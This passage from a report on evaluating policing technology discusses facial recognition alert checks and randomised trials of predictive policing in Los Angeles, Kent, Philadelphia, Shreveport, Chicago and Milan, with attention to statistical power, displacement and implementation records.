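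The similarity scores allow another rough estimate of how many rejected alerts were correct. In Soho and Romford, officers checked six alerts with scores of 0.61 or higher, and all six were right. Of the 11 they checked with lower scores, only two were right. Officers rejected another 16 alerts without stopping anyone, and 15 of those had scores below 0.61. If those 15 were right as often as the checked alerts with similar scores, about three were correct matches (15 × 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 2.7). That is probably too high, because officers rejected some alerts that were obviously wrong, such as those where the two pictures showed people of different sexes.

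### Correcting for operators' choices

Checking a random sample of the rejected alerts is a better way to deal with selective verification. Suppose a trial produces 200 alerts, and operators accept 120 and reject 80. Officers stop all 120 people and find that 90 are the right person, so the force reports that 75% of its stops were correct.

An evaluator then picks 20 of the 80 rejected alerts at random and finds that five were right. Each alert in the sample stands for four, so about 20 of the 80 were probably right. This gives two new results:

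- The software's precision is about 55% (90 + 20 = 110 correct alerts out of 200).
- Operators wrongly reject about 18% of correct alerts (20 out of 110).

The sample is small, so the number of correct alerts among the 80 could plausibly be from about 7 to 39, which would put the software's precision between about 49% and 65%. Checking 40 rejected alerts instead of 20 would narrow the range.

It is hard to find out which of the 20 were right. Officers could hardly justify stopping people they believe are innocent just to improve the statistics. Instead, trained examiners could compare the saved pictures with several other photographs of the listed person, without time pressure. The force would need a legal basis for keeping the pictures long enough, and the examiners would still make some mistakes.

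Seeded volunteers provide a firmer answer because the evaluator knows who the volunteers are. If the system correctly flags volunteers 40 times and operators reject six of those alerts, the operators are wrongly rejecting about 15% of correct alerts. This works only if the operators can't tell which alerts are for volunteers.

In a blind second review, another officer judges the same two pictures without knowing the first officer's decision, the similarity score or the alleged offence. The type of offence doesn't show whether two faces match, and a serious one may make an officer more willing to order a stop, though operators in South Wales found such details useful. If the second officer disagrees with 30 of the 200 decisions, those 30 are good ones to examine more closely. The reviewer should also see some pairs for which the evaluator knows the answer, because two officers who accept everything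 will always agree, even if half the matches are wrong.

In shadow running, the system runs on live video but nobody acts on its alerts, so officers' reactions can't affect the results. The evaluator can record what the system would flag at several thresholds, or at hours when no street team is working. Suppose 50 volunteers walk past, and the system flags 30 at its usual threshold and 40 at a lower one. The lower threshold finds ten more volunteers, and the evaluator can count how many more false alerts it produces.

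A shadow run can't show how officers would handle the alerts. It also scans the public's faces without helping to find anyone, and an officer who sees an alert for a dangerous suspect may find it hard to ignore. A force can avoid the last two problems by using recorded video of volunteers, as NPL did, but then it no longer tests the system under live conditions.

A force can account for site selection by choosing some of its sites and shifts at random. It first lists every combination of site and shift that it could staff and justify, such as six shifts at each of ten sites. It then draws 12 of these 60 at random and lets commanders choose 12 of the rest. Suppose the commanders' shifts produce 36 correct alerts and the random shifts produce 12. The force can then expect about three correct alerts per shift while it has one van to send to the best places, but only about one from an average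 shift on its list. The second figure is more useful for deciding whether to buy several more vans.

Randomising shifts will not correct a biased watchlist, because the crew takes the same kind of list to every site. To address that bias, the force has to set its watchlist criteria before the trial and record everyone who met them, including the people it left off and why. An evaluator can then compare the people listed with those left off by age, sex, ethnicity, offence and photo quality.

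## Comparing predicted patrols with ordinary policing

Testing a tool at randomly chosen sites shows how it performs in an average place, but not what police would have achieved there without it. In 2011, after an unprecedented crime wave, police in Santa Cruz, California, tried crime prediction software across the city for six months, and crime seemed to fall. In *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, the economist Mastrobuoni (2019) considers the result inconclusive, partly because the experiment at first had no control group. Any exceptional peak is partly due to chance, so crime would probably have fallen somewhat whatever the police did.

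A force without the software would still send patrols somewhere. Most large forces already have analysts who map recent crimes and direct officers to hot spots. Suppose a district has 100 burglaries a month under ordinary policing, 90 when extra patrols go to squares chosen by an analyst, and 88 when the same patrols go to squares chosen by software. The software is responsible for preventing only two of the 12 burglaries, because the analyst's patrols would have prevented the other ten. A force deciding whether to buy the software should compare it with the analyst or map it would replace.

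### Los Angeles and Kent: an algorithm against analysts

Mohler, Short and colleagues made this comparison in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013 (*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, 2015). Each day, an analyst and the earthquake-style algorithm each marked 20 squares per shift, 150 metres on a side, on a map as likely sites of burglary, car theft or theft from cars. Once both maps were ready, officers received one at random for the next 24 hours.

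The trial covered 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which one they were using. Officers spent their spare time on duty in the marked squares and chose their own tactics. Each division used both maps, on different days, so the same officers worked the same streets under both conditions.

A patrol may prevent the crime that a forecast predicted, so the researchers measured accuracy using maps that officers had not received. In the Southwest division, they scored the algorithm's map on days when officers used the analyst's, and vice versa. In Kent, England, officers received neither map. The researchers also scored a simple map of the squares with the most crimes in the past seven days. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside the chosen squares.

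| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day map | Share of land in the squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.32% |

The algorithm captured between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts. This is good evidence that it forecast better than they did. But the analysts may have been easy to beat, since none of them did significantly better than the seven-day map, which takes no expertise to produce.

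The algorithm used a year of data and mostly selected the same places repeatedly. In Southwest, 97% of its squares were selected again the next day and 62% a month later. A map of the squares with the most crime over the past year might therefore have done nearly as well. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier tests on historical data in which similar models beat long-term maps, but they report no such comparison for this trial.

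The researchers also had a stake in the result. Two of them had founded PredPol, a company selling predictive policing services. They and three co-authors held its stock, and the other two authors worked for the police forces in the trial. The researchers disclosed all this and published enough detail for outsiders to check their main claims.

### Where the 7.4% fall in crime comes from

The best-known result of the trial is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. This figure doesn't come from comparing the algorithm's days with the analyst's. For each kind of day, the researchers estimated how crime varied with the time officers spent in the squares:

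crimes per day = μ + β × minutes of patrol in the squares

Here μ is the number of crimes a division would expect without these patrols. On days assigned to the algorithm, β was about −0.00098, or roughly one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. Officers spent about 620 minutes a day in the squares, so the estimated reduction was 4.3 crimes a week out of about 58, or 7.4%.

But only the map officers used was chosen at random, and they patrolled the squares when they had time. When there are many crimes, officers are busy answering calls and have less time for the squares. Days with less patrol would then have more crime even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mastrobuoni also notes that this part of the evidence is not experimental.

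On the analyst's days, β was about half as large and not statistically significant. Chance could easily explain the gap between the two estimates, which is 0.00051 with a standard error of about 0.00067, so the results don't show that the algorithm's patrols worked and the analyst's didn't. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant difference between algorithm and analyst, but Mohler and colleagues report no test of that difference.

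Their tables do allow a direct comparison of the randomised days.

| Division | Crimes per day with the algorithm's map | Crimes per day with the analyst's map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the algorithm's days. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7% less crime to 5% more. The trial therefore didn't show that the algorithm prevented more crime than the analyst.

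The trial was too small to settle this. If the estimates of β are right, there should have been about 4% less crime on the algorithm's days than on the analyst's. The standard error of this comparison is roughly √(2/C), where C is the number of crimes on each kind of day. An 80% chance of detecting a 4% difference requires 2.8 × √(2/C) = 0.04, which gives a C of 9,800, but the trial had only about 2,000 crimes on each kind of day.

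Patrols may also have affected crime on the next day, when officers could have been using the other map. This would make the two kinds of day look more alike. The researchers thought such effects usually fade within hours, but suggested that future trials could randomise whole weeks or leave gaps between conditions.

The estimated savings also depend on the comparison. Mohler and colleagues projected that the algorithm would save about $17 million a year across Los Angeles, compared with no patrols in the squares. By the same method, the analysts' maps would save about $8 million. Even if both estimates are right, switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm would save only about $9 million a year.

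### Plainfield: two ways to score a forecast

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares predictions by PredPol (later renamed Geolitica) for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018 with the crimes police recorded. Plainfield police had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, so the forecasts were in effect an unplanned shadow run. The journalists still removed the few predictions for squares that an officer had visited.

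The Markup found that less than 1% of the software's predictions matched a reported crime. The rate was 0.6% for robbery or aggravated assault (32 of 5,722 predictions) and 0.1% for burglary. These rates are not comparable with the 4.7% in Los Angeles, because The Markup divided by the number of predictions, while Mohler and colleagues divided by the number of crimes. The first measure resembles precision in facial recognition, and the second resembles TPIR.

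| | Share of predictions that came true | Share of crimes predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plainfield | 0.6% for robbery and assault, 0.1% for burglary | 10% (34 of 336) |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | About 1% (46 of 4,680) | 4.7% (46 of 986) |

The figure of 4,680 comes from 40 squares a day for 117 days. The Los Angeles forecasts were therefore also wrong about 99% of the time by the Plainfield measure. Plainfield's 10% doesn't show that its forecasts were better, because its squares may have covered a larger share of the city. The journalists also enlarged the squares slightly to avoid understating the software's accuracy.

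The first measure depends largely on the number of predictions. Geolitica made 10,141 burglary predictions for Plainfield, where police recorded 116 burglaries. Even if it had predicted every burglary exactly once, only about 1.1% of its predictions would have come true. Patrol officers can still learn from the measure that they could visit a thousand of these squares and come across only one burglary.

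The second measure is a better test of the forecasts, but only when compared with a baseline. Predicting 10% of crimes is impressive if the squares cover 1% of the city, but no better than chance if they cover 10%. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not report how random squares or a map of earlier crimes would have scored.

### Philadelphia: a marked car and an uncertain result

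In Philadelphia, researchers wanted to know what police should do with a forecast. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, sorted 20 police districts into five groups of four similar districts. Within each group, they randomly assigned one district to each of four conditions:

- **Control:** police had no access to the software and patrolled as usual.
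- **Awareness:** officers learned at roll-call which squares the software had picked, and visited them when they could.
- **Marked car:** officers got the same information, and a marked police car also patrolled the squares.
- **Unmarked car:** the extra car was unmarked, and its officers often wore plain clothes.

The software, HunchLab, chose three squares about 150 metres wide in each district for one eight-hour shift a day. The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015, then violent crime for another three months after a new random assignment. Patrol cars could hardly stay within a single city block, so the researchers also counted crimes in the adjacent squares.

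| Condition | Property crime compared with control | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | 11% more | 57% less to 175% more |
| Unmarked car | 13% more | 57% less to 184% more |
| Marked car | 31% less | 73% less to 78% more |

The 31% fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), though a fall of that size would matter to any police force. The results for violence are even less certain, because the areas counted in the five control districts had only 24 violent crimes in three months.

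CrimeSolutions rates the programme "No Effects", but the intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. They are consistent with anything from a very large benefit to a large increase in crime, so "inconclusive" would be a more accurate rating.

The comparison also can't separate the software's effect from the car's, because control districts had neither. To separate them, the researchers would have needed another group of districts where a marked car patrolled squares chosen by an analyst. They openly acknowledged that they assumed the software forecast better than chance and set out to test the patrols.

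### Why 20 districts were too few

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *Was the pope to blame?* (Taylor and Ratcliffe, 2020), by two of the Philadelphia researchers, puts the power of the marked-car comparison at only 14%. The title refers to a papal visit in 2015 that took up police time and might have prevented a longer trial.

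One cause was the small number of crimes. Each condition covered five districts for 90 days, or 450 district-days. In the forecast squares, excluding adjacent ones, at least one property crime occurred on about 15 district-days in the control districts and six in the marked-car districts. The marked-car figure is 60% lower, but the comparison is based on only about 21 district-days with a crime.

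If all the district-days had been independent, the power would still have been about 64%. But days in the same district tend to be alike. A district with a busy shopping street may have more thefts than its neighbour on nearly every day, so 90 days there provide less information than 90 days spread over 90 districts. When a trial randomises whole districts, statisticians account for this with the design effect:

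design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of days in each district, and r measures how alike those days are. It is 0 when two days in the same district are no more alike than two days in different districts, and 1 when every day in a district is the same. The power figures in Taylor and Ratcliffe imply an r of about 0.135, which gives a design effect of 1 + 89 × 0.135, or about 13.

The 450 district-days therefore provided about as much information as 35 independent ones (450 ÷ 13). With a crime on 3.3% of days, 35 days would include about one with a crime in the control group. By this calculation, even if patrols had prevented every property crime in the squares, the chance of a significant result would have been less than one in three.

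Taylor and Ratcliffe calculated how different designs would have changed the trial's statistical power, first with a standard formula and then with simulations based on its data.

| Design | Power by formula | Power by simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five control and five marked-car districts for 90 days | 14% | 25% |
| The same districts for 180 days | 14% | 24% |
| 46 districts instead of ten | 32% | 63% |
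| Forecast areas 15 times larger | 85% | Over 99% |

Running the trial for longer hardly helps, because the extra days come from the same districts, and each district can provide only as much information as 1/r, or about seven, independent days. Adding districts works better, but by the formula the researchers would need about 100 per condition to reach 80% power. RAND's trial in Shreveport also had too few districts and crimes.

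Larger forecast areas make a fall in crime easier to detect because crime is more common in them. But the table assumes that one car would still reduce crime by 60% in an area 15 times as large, which is hard to believe. The simulations, however, show a good chance of detecting a fall of only 12% in areas that large.

Philadelphia could also have randomised days within districts, as Los Angeles did. If all ten districts had decided at random each morning whether to send out the marked car, each would have served as its own control. Differences between districts would have largely cancelled out, and statistical power could have been close to 64% without any extra districts or days. This design works only if the effect of a patrol wears off before the next draw.

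### Milan: two police forces and one program

An existing rota can sometimes provide a comparison without a formal experiment. In Milan, two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, divide the city into three sectors. The Polizia covers two and the Carabinieri one, and they rotate about every six hours. Which force handles a robbery therefore depends on where and when it happens, not on which force wants the case.

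In 2008, the Polizia began using KeyCrime, a program that links robberies of shops, banks and other businesses when the same people seem to have committed them. It then predicts where and when those robbers will strike next. At first, the Carabinieri had nothing similar. Mastrobuoni compared how often each force "cleared" a robbery, meaning it made an arrest before the same group struck again.

The Polizia might simply have been the better force. To allow for this, Mastrobuoni used the first robbery in each series, when KeyCrime had no earlier robberies to work from. The table shows the results for 2008 and 2009.

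| | Polizia | Carabinieri | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First robbery in a series | 14.8% | 13.0% | 1.8 points |
| Later robberies | 15.0% | 5.6% | 9.4 points |

The two forces did about equally well on first robberies, but the Polizia cleared far more of the later ones. Subtracting the first gap from the second, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated benefit of about eight percentage points. The estimate is uncertain (about zero to 16 points), partly because the Carabinieri cleared only nine of their 161 later robberies.

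Two further checks support the result. The Polizia waited a day before interviewing victims, so its predictions were out of date if the robbers struck again on the same day. The Polizia cleared less than 5% of these same-day robberies but more than 15% of those a day later, while the Carabinieri showed no such jump. After prosecutors made the Polizia share its predictions in 2010, the gap between the two forces' clearance rates for later robberies shrank from about nine percentage points to two.

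These checks make it unlikely that the Polizia was simply better at catching repeat robbers. But KeyCrime came with a team of four officers who interviewed victims, collected security footage and helped link the robberies, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of the program and the team. A similar team with an ordinary database might have achieved much of that benefit. Mastrobuoni argues that the combined effect is what matters for policy, which is reasonable for a city deciding whether to copy Milan.

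The study also measures arrests rather than crimes prevented. Mastrobuoni estimates from the clearance rates that the higher rate would cut the average number of robberies by a repeat group from about 18 to six, because police would catch the robbers sooner. According to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, KeyCrime's founder had approached Mastrobuoni about the research, and the evaluation guided the product's development.

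### Crime that moves to the next street

A patrol may prevent a burglary or displace it to another street. It may also protect nearby streets that police don't visit, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a study that asked more than 130 offenders what they would do if two police cars drove past in a short time. About 63% said they would offend later or elsewhere, and 23% said they would stop for the day.

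Both effects can mislead an evaluator who compares patrolled squares with nearby unpatrolled ones. Suppose each group of squares would normally have 20 burglaries.

| What the patrols do | Patrolled squares | Nearby squares | Apparent benefit | Real benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move eight burglaries to the nearby squares | 12 | 28 | 16 fewer | None |
| Prevent eight burglaries in the patrolled squares and four nearby | 12 | 16 | 4 fewer | 12 fewer |

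One solution is to count crime over a larger area. Mohler and colleagues counted it across whole divisions, so a burglary that moved a few streets away would still be in their total. But a small effect in the squares is hard to see among all the other crimes in the division.

The reported 7.4% reduction in crime is also hard to reconcile with the number of crimes in the squares. In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes when officers didn't have its map and 3.9% when they did. Even preventing every crime in the squares could not have reduced the division's total by 7.4%. Most of the reduction would have had to come from the patrols' effect spreading to other streets. That is possible, since an offender who sees a patrol may stay at home for hours, but the trial provides no direct evidence of it.

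In Philadelphia, the researchers also checked whether offenders waited for the marked car to leave. In the eight hours after its shift, property crime was about 40% less likely than in the control districts, but this too was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). A graph in Taylor and Ratcliffe shows property crime across the marked-car districts dipping below its expected range during the trial. That suggests the car didn't just push crime into other parts of the district. However, the dip began before the trial did, probably in part because of how they smoothed the data.

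Mastrobuoni found no sign that robbers in Milan avoided the sectors that the Polizia was patrolling. Bank robberies in the city fell from about 1.4 to 0.5 a month per 100,000 residents between 2008 and 2011. They also began to fall in the wider province, where large-scale displacement would have increased them. He cautions that a fall in crime after the software's introduction is weak evidence on its own.

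### Separating the algorithm from the patrol

A trial can separate the effect of an algorithm from that of extra patrols by testing them in every combination.

| | Usual patrols | Extra patrols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Analyst's map or map of past crimes** | A | B |
| **Algorithm's map** | C | D |

Comparing extra patrols directed by the algorithm with an equal amount of extra patrol directed without it shows what the algorithm adds. Comparing ordinary policing with extra patrols directed without the algorithm shows what the extra patrols add. Los Angeles came close to the first comparison. Philadelphia's marked-car comparison was closer to comparing ordinary policing with extra patrols directed by the algorithm, so both the map and the amount of patrol changed at once.

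The evidence for the algorithm is therefore mostly about forecasting. In Los Angeles and Kent it predicted more crimes than the analysts did, but none of these studies shows that patrols following an algorithm's map prevented more crime than the same patrols would have with an analyst's map. The case for extra patrols at hot spots is stronger and rests on much older research. Ratcliffe and colleagues cite a review in which 80% of hot-spot policing programmes reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder.

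An algorithm could be worth buying even if it only matched the analysts. In Los Angeles, each analyst spent one and a half to two hours a day choosing squares, and the Kent analyst spent three to four. A force that mainly wants to save this time could run an equivalence test, with the margin set at the most extra crime it would tolerate. If the margin were 2%, the Los Angeles result would not be precise enough, because it is consistent with up to 5% more crime on the algorithm's days. The force should also test a map of the past year's crimes, which would save the same time and might cost nothing.

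## Checking that the tool was used as planned

A trial that compares an algorithm's map with an analyst's works only if officers follow the maps. If the trial finds no difference in crime, the software may be useless, but officers may also have ignored it, or followed it without knowing what to do once they arrived. A force should stop paying for useless software, but if nobody used the software, the trial provides little evidence about it.

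Evaluators call it theory failure when a plan would not have worked even if everyone had followed it, and implementation failure when people did not follow it. They can't tell from crime figures which one happened, but they often can from records of what officers did.

| Possible cause of a null result | What the records would show |
| --- | --- |
| The forecasts added nothing | Officers patrolled the forecast squares, but an ordinary map would have sent them to much the same places |
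| Officers did not use the forecasts | Officers rarely opened the map or rarely went to the squares |
| Nobody had decided what officers should do | Officers went to the squares, but each team did something different |
| The planned response does not work | Officers went to the right squares and did what the plan required, and crime stayed the same |

The trial may also have been too small to detect a real effect, so an evaluator should check its statistical power. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the Philadelphia researcher Jerry Ratcliffe told a workshop that predictive policing needs both accurate predictions and a well-implemented response. Two American pilots had trouble mainly with the response.

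### Shreveport: the maps arrived but the meetings never happened

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested crime forecasts from June to December 2012. The RAND researchers Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) describe the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*. The police selected six of the city's 13 districts. They randomly assigned two of the four high-crime districts to the forecasts and two to a control group, then randomly assigned one of the two lower-crime districts to each group.

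Both groups of districts had overtime money for extra patrols against property crime. In the forecast districts, officers were to patrol squares about 120 metres wide where a statistical model predicted a high risk of property crime in the next month. In the control districts, they went to clusters of recent crimes shown on an ordinary map. As designed, the trial could therefore separate the effect of the forecasts from that of extra patrols, which the Philadelphia trial could not do.

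The plan combined a "prediction model", in which analysts would supply the maps, with a "prevention model", in which commanders would meet every month to agree on what officers should do in the squares. The analysts supplied the maps, and from the third month they also added recent crimes and police activity every day, because officers had asked for more current information. But the monthly meetings never took place. The police chief supported the trial, but the team running it had no permission to tell district commanders how to use the forecasts.

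The commanders therefore ran two different programmes.

| | Districts A and B | District C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrols | Two cars with two officers each, who did not answer routine calls | Two cars with one officer each, who also answered calls |
| Focus | People breaking local ordinances or acting suspiciously, whom officers asked about property crime | Drugs and truancy |
| Supervision | A sergeant dedicated to the programme | A supervisor who also had other duties |
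| Officer hours | 4,062 for both districts | 1,171 |

The three districts' combined effort also fell over time, from about 1,200 hours a month from June to August to only about 400 a month after that. Holidays, illness and injuries left Districts A and B short of officers. In District C, officers preferred other overtime work, partly because few of the available cars had air conditioning.

The control districts spent 5,999 hours on their own extra patrols, about 15% more than the forecast districts. They did much more in the last two months, when police expected thefts of Christmas presents. By then the trial was comparing a weak version of the new programme with a strong version of the old one.

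Property crime fell by about 40 offences per forecast district and 24 per control district compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of about 54, so the real effect could be from about 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to detect the effect reliably.

In the first four months, however, Districts A and B had 35% less property crime than their matched control districts, a statistically significant difference. District C showed no such fall. It is tempting to conclude that the programme works when officers put in enough effort, but the evidence for this is weak:

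- Crime in the two groups had drifted apart by similar amounts several times in the previous five years.
- The biggest gap between the forecast and control districts came in September, after patrol hours had fallen by almost two thirds. RAND suggests that patrols may have a delayed effect, or that the daily maps helped, but it may also have been chance.
- Police ran joint operations in Districts A and B and booked most of the hours to A. The accounts show no hours at all for B in June, although B already had 24 fewer crimes than expected from the change in its control district. Nobody can tell from these records how much patrol B really had.

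Hunt and colleagues say that low statistical power, implementation failure or theory failure could explain the overall result. Implementation clearly failed, at least for the prevention model. There are also signs of theory failure, since the forecast squares changed little from month to month and officers looking at new maps remarked that they already knew where the hot spots were.

Nobody specified what officers should do in the squares, which the researchers also count as a possible theory failure. This seems better described as an implementation failure, because the plan included a way to decide this and the commanders didn't use it.

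A force can check one part of the theory before a trial begins by comparing the two maps. If each map marks 20 squares and 16 are the same, the patrols can differ in only four squares, so even excellent forecasts for those four would hardly change the district's crime total. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the Shreveport trial, suggests this comparison for future research, along with equal effort in both groups and checks on what officers do.

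### Chicago: a list without instructions

In Chicago, the tool produced a list of people, and the police had even less of a plan for using it. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which had 426 names and went to district commanders in March 2013.

The score depended on a person's links to murder victims. If police had arrested a man together with someone who was later murdered, he had a first-degree link. If they had arrested him with a friend, and had arrested that friend with someone who was later murdered, he had a second-degree link. The model counted links from the past five years, giving more weight to recent ones, and estimated how many times more likely he was than the general public to be murdered. Some estimates ran into the thousands, probably because of the curve the developers had fitted,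 so the highest score was "500+".

The police were unwilling to choose people for the list at random. They had planned to include the 20 highest scorers in each of the 22 districts and everyone with a score of 500 or more. But some districts had few high scorers, and staff revised the list using police intelligence, so many people with similar scores were not on it. The researchers used these people as a comparison group, giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests, earlier police contact and risk score. The weighted group still had a lower average score (209 against 269). The analysis adjusted for this difference but could not adjust for what staff knew about the people they chose.

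Over the next year, people on the list were not significantly more or less likely than the matched group to be victims of a shooting or a murder. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate is based on the arrests of nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The published figures imply a range of about 1.2 to 6.7 times, and arrest for a shooting was one of five outcomes the researchers tested.

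How officers used the list helps explain these results. Headquarters gave commanders no specific instructions and expected them to choose suitable measures themselves. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of the presentations, and only nine included a real discussion of it. Seven districts sent officers to find people on the list, ten told officers to approach them if they came across them, and five did some of each. The researchers told a reporter that, with up to 11 programmes running at once, the list "just got lost", according to Digital Trends.

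The list did change what officers did. People on it were 39% more likely than the comparison group to have recorded contact with police, though Saunders and colleagues point out that officers may simply have recorded more of their contacts with people on the list. The extra contact did not explain the additional arrests for shootings. The police suggested that officers had looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, they were using it to solve shootings rather than prevent them. Another possible explanation is that staff had put people on the list whom they already suspected of violence.

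The Chicago result is weak evidence about whether warning and helping people at high risk would protect them, because only one of the 22 districts formally visited people on the list together with an organisation that arranged services. The list also included only three of the city's 405 murder victims that year, so protecting everyone on it perfectly would have saved three people. Preventing more murders would have required stopping people on the list from killing others.

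### When the police have already changed the software

Five days after the study appeared, the Chicago Police Department replied in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) that the study was out of date. The department said officers were now using version 5, which was "more than 3 times as accurate". The new version relied mainly on a person's own recent history, such as being shot or arrested for violence, instead of links to murder victims. The department also said that police, community members and social services now made home visits in every district.

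The department was right that RAND had not tested the model's accuracy, as the researchers had written. But greater accuracy would not solve the main problem they had found, which was that officers didn't know what to do with the names. The home visits might solve it if officers carried them out well, but nobody could tell from the pilot because only one district had tried them.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated the newer versions of the model, versions 2 to 5. The department had referred to "repeated quantitative evaluations", by which it may have meant the developers' own tests.

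By July 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because the model now covered everyone arrested in a four-year period. The inspectors found that the scores had not changed between August 2016 and January 2019, so someone shot in 2017 kept the score from before the shooting. Training material still described version 3. One commander thought that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data identified 16% as members. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and nobody monitored who did so or why.

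A sixth version, under a new name, replaced the list in January 2019. The police ended the programme that November, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants. Hollywood, one of the RAND researchers, recalls in a 2024 presentation, *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, that the police never worked out what to do with the sixth version's predictions either.

Developers will often have a newer version of a tool by the time an evaluation of it appears. Evaluators can prepare for this by reporting on the software separately from how people used it. A new algorithm may make the accuracy results obsolete, but findings about missing instructions still apply until those instructions are written.

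### The effect of offering a tool and the effect of using it

When only some teams use a tool, a randomised trial can report two effects. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of offering the tool, measured by comparing all the shifts that were offered it with all those that were not, whether or not officers used it. The complier average causal effect is the effect of using the tool, and it applies only to shifts that use the tool when offered it.

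Suppose a force randomly offers a crime map to half of its shifts, and officers follow it on 40% of those shifts. They tend to follow it when the shift is quiet and they have time. The table shows the average number of crimes per shift.

| Type of shift | Share of shifts | Crimes if not offered the map | Crimes if offered the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet, so officers follow the map if they have it | 40% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
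| Busy, so officers ignore the map | 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| All shifts | 100% | 5.2 | 5.0 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row and the 3.5 for shifts that followed the map, plus the 6.0 for those that ignored it. In the group without the map, nobody knows which shifts would have followed it. The effect of offering the map is 5.0 − 5.2, or 0.2 fewer crimes per shift. Since the map changed nothing on the busy shifts, the whole reduction must come from the 40% that used it:

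effect of using the tool = effect of offering it ÷ (share using it when offered − share using it when not offered)

Here that gives 0.2 ÷ (0.4 − 0) = 0.5 fewer crimes per shift, which matches the fall from 4.0 to 3.5 on quiet shifts.

Dropping the teams that ignored the tool undoes the randomisation, even though it may look like a fairer test. Comparing only the compliant shifts with the group that had no map gives 3.5 crimes against 5.2, or 1.7 fewer, which is more than three times the real effect. Compliant shifts were quiet to begin with, so this comparison would show 1.2 fewer crimes (4.0 against 5.2) even if the map did nothing.

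The 35% fall in Shreveport has a similar weakness, because it comes from the districts and months in which officers put in the most effort. Chicago's study avoided this mistake by counting everyone on the list, whatever officers did about them. But the formula couldn't have given a reliable estimate of the effect of using the list, because the police had not chosen people at random and nobody had defined what using the list meant.

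The formula also assumes that the offer has no effect on teams that don't use the tool. This would be wrong if officers saw the map at roll-call and later drove past two of its squares without recording it. The evaluator also has to know how many of the other shifts use the map. If 10% of them did, the difference in use between the two groups would fall to 0.3, and the same difference of 0.2 in outcomes would imply an effect of 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67.

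Dividing by 0.4 makes both the estimate and its margin of error 2.5 times as large, so it can't make an inconclusive trial conclusive. At 40% compliance, a trial needs about six times as many shifts as at full compliance to detect the same effect of use (1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25). Getting more officers to use the tool is usually cheaper than running a trial six times as long.

A chief who expects officers to behave as they did in the trial should decide whether to buy the tool based on the effect of offering it. The effect of using it helps a chief decide whether to put more work into training and staffing, but that effect may not hold for the busy shifts, since nobody has seen what happens when officers on those shifts follow the map.

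### What to record on every shift

The force needs to know what happened on each shift to calculate either effect or explain a null result. The entries below are invented.

| What to record | Example | What it helps to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output and its version | Map from version 5, updated at 5 am | Whether officers had current information |
| Who saw it and when | Sergeant opened it at 6.50, and both car crews saw it at 7.00 | Whether the tool reached the people who were meant to use it |
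| What they did | 14 minutes in square 8, spoke to two shopkeepers | Whether officers followed the plan, and how much effort they put in |
| Why they overrode it | Skipped square 3 because of a road accident | Whether the problem was staffing or distrust of the forecast |

Officers should choose the reason for an override from a short menu at the time, since they may not remember it a week later. The menu should list "called away" and "forecast looked wrong" separately, because a better algorithm won't help if most overrides are for emergency calls. Officers who reject facial recognition alerts could use a similar menu.

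The force should keep the same records for shifts without the tool, apart from those about its output. Otherwise it can't tell whether those shifts had as much patrol, or whether their officers saw the map anyway. It should also start keeping records before the trial. Shreveport hadn't systematically collected its officers' records of street interviews before then, so it had no earlier figures for comparison. Vehicle location data can help check what officers write down, especially if their commander has told them to produce more contacts.

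Somebody then has to read the records while the trial is running. In Shreveport, the fall in patrol hours was visible by the end of September, almost three months before the trial ended. A force can decide beforehand how many hours each group should put in and what it will do if one falls short, such as bringing in more officers or pausing the trial. If it changes the programme partway through, it should note the date and report the results before and after the change separately.

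## Counting benefits, costs and harms

Even if officers use a tool as planned, the force still has to find out whether it did any good. Police usually cite arrests as evidence of the benefits of live facial recognition. Wilding and Booth report that the Home Office cites more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025, and Essex Police counts over 120 among its "strong operational outcomes".

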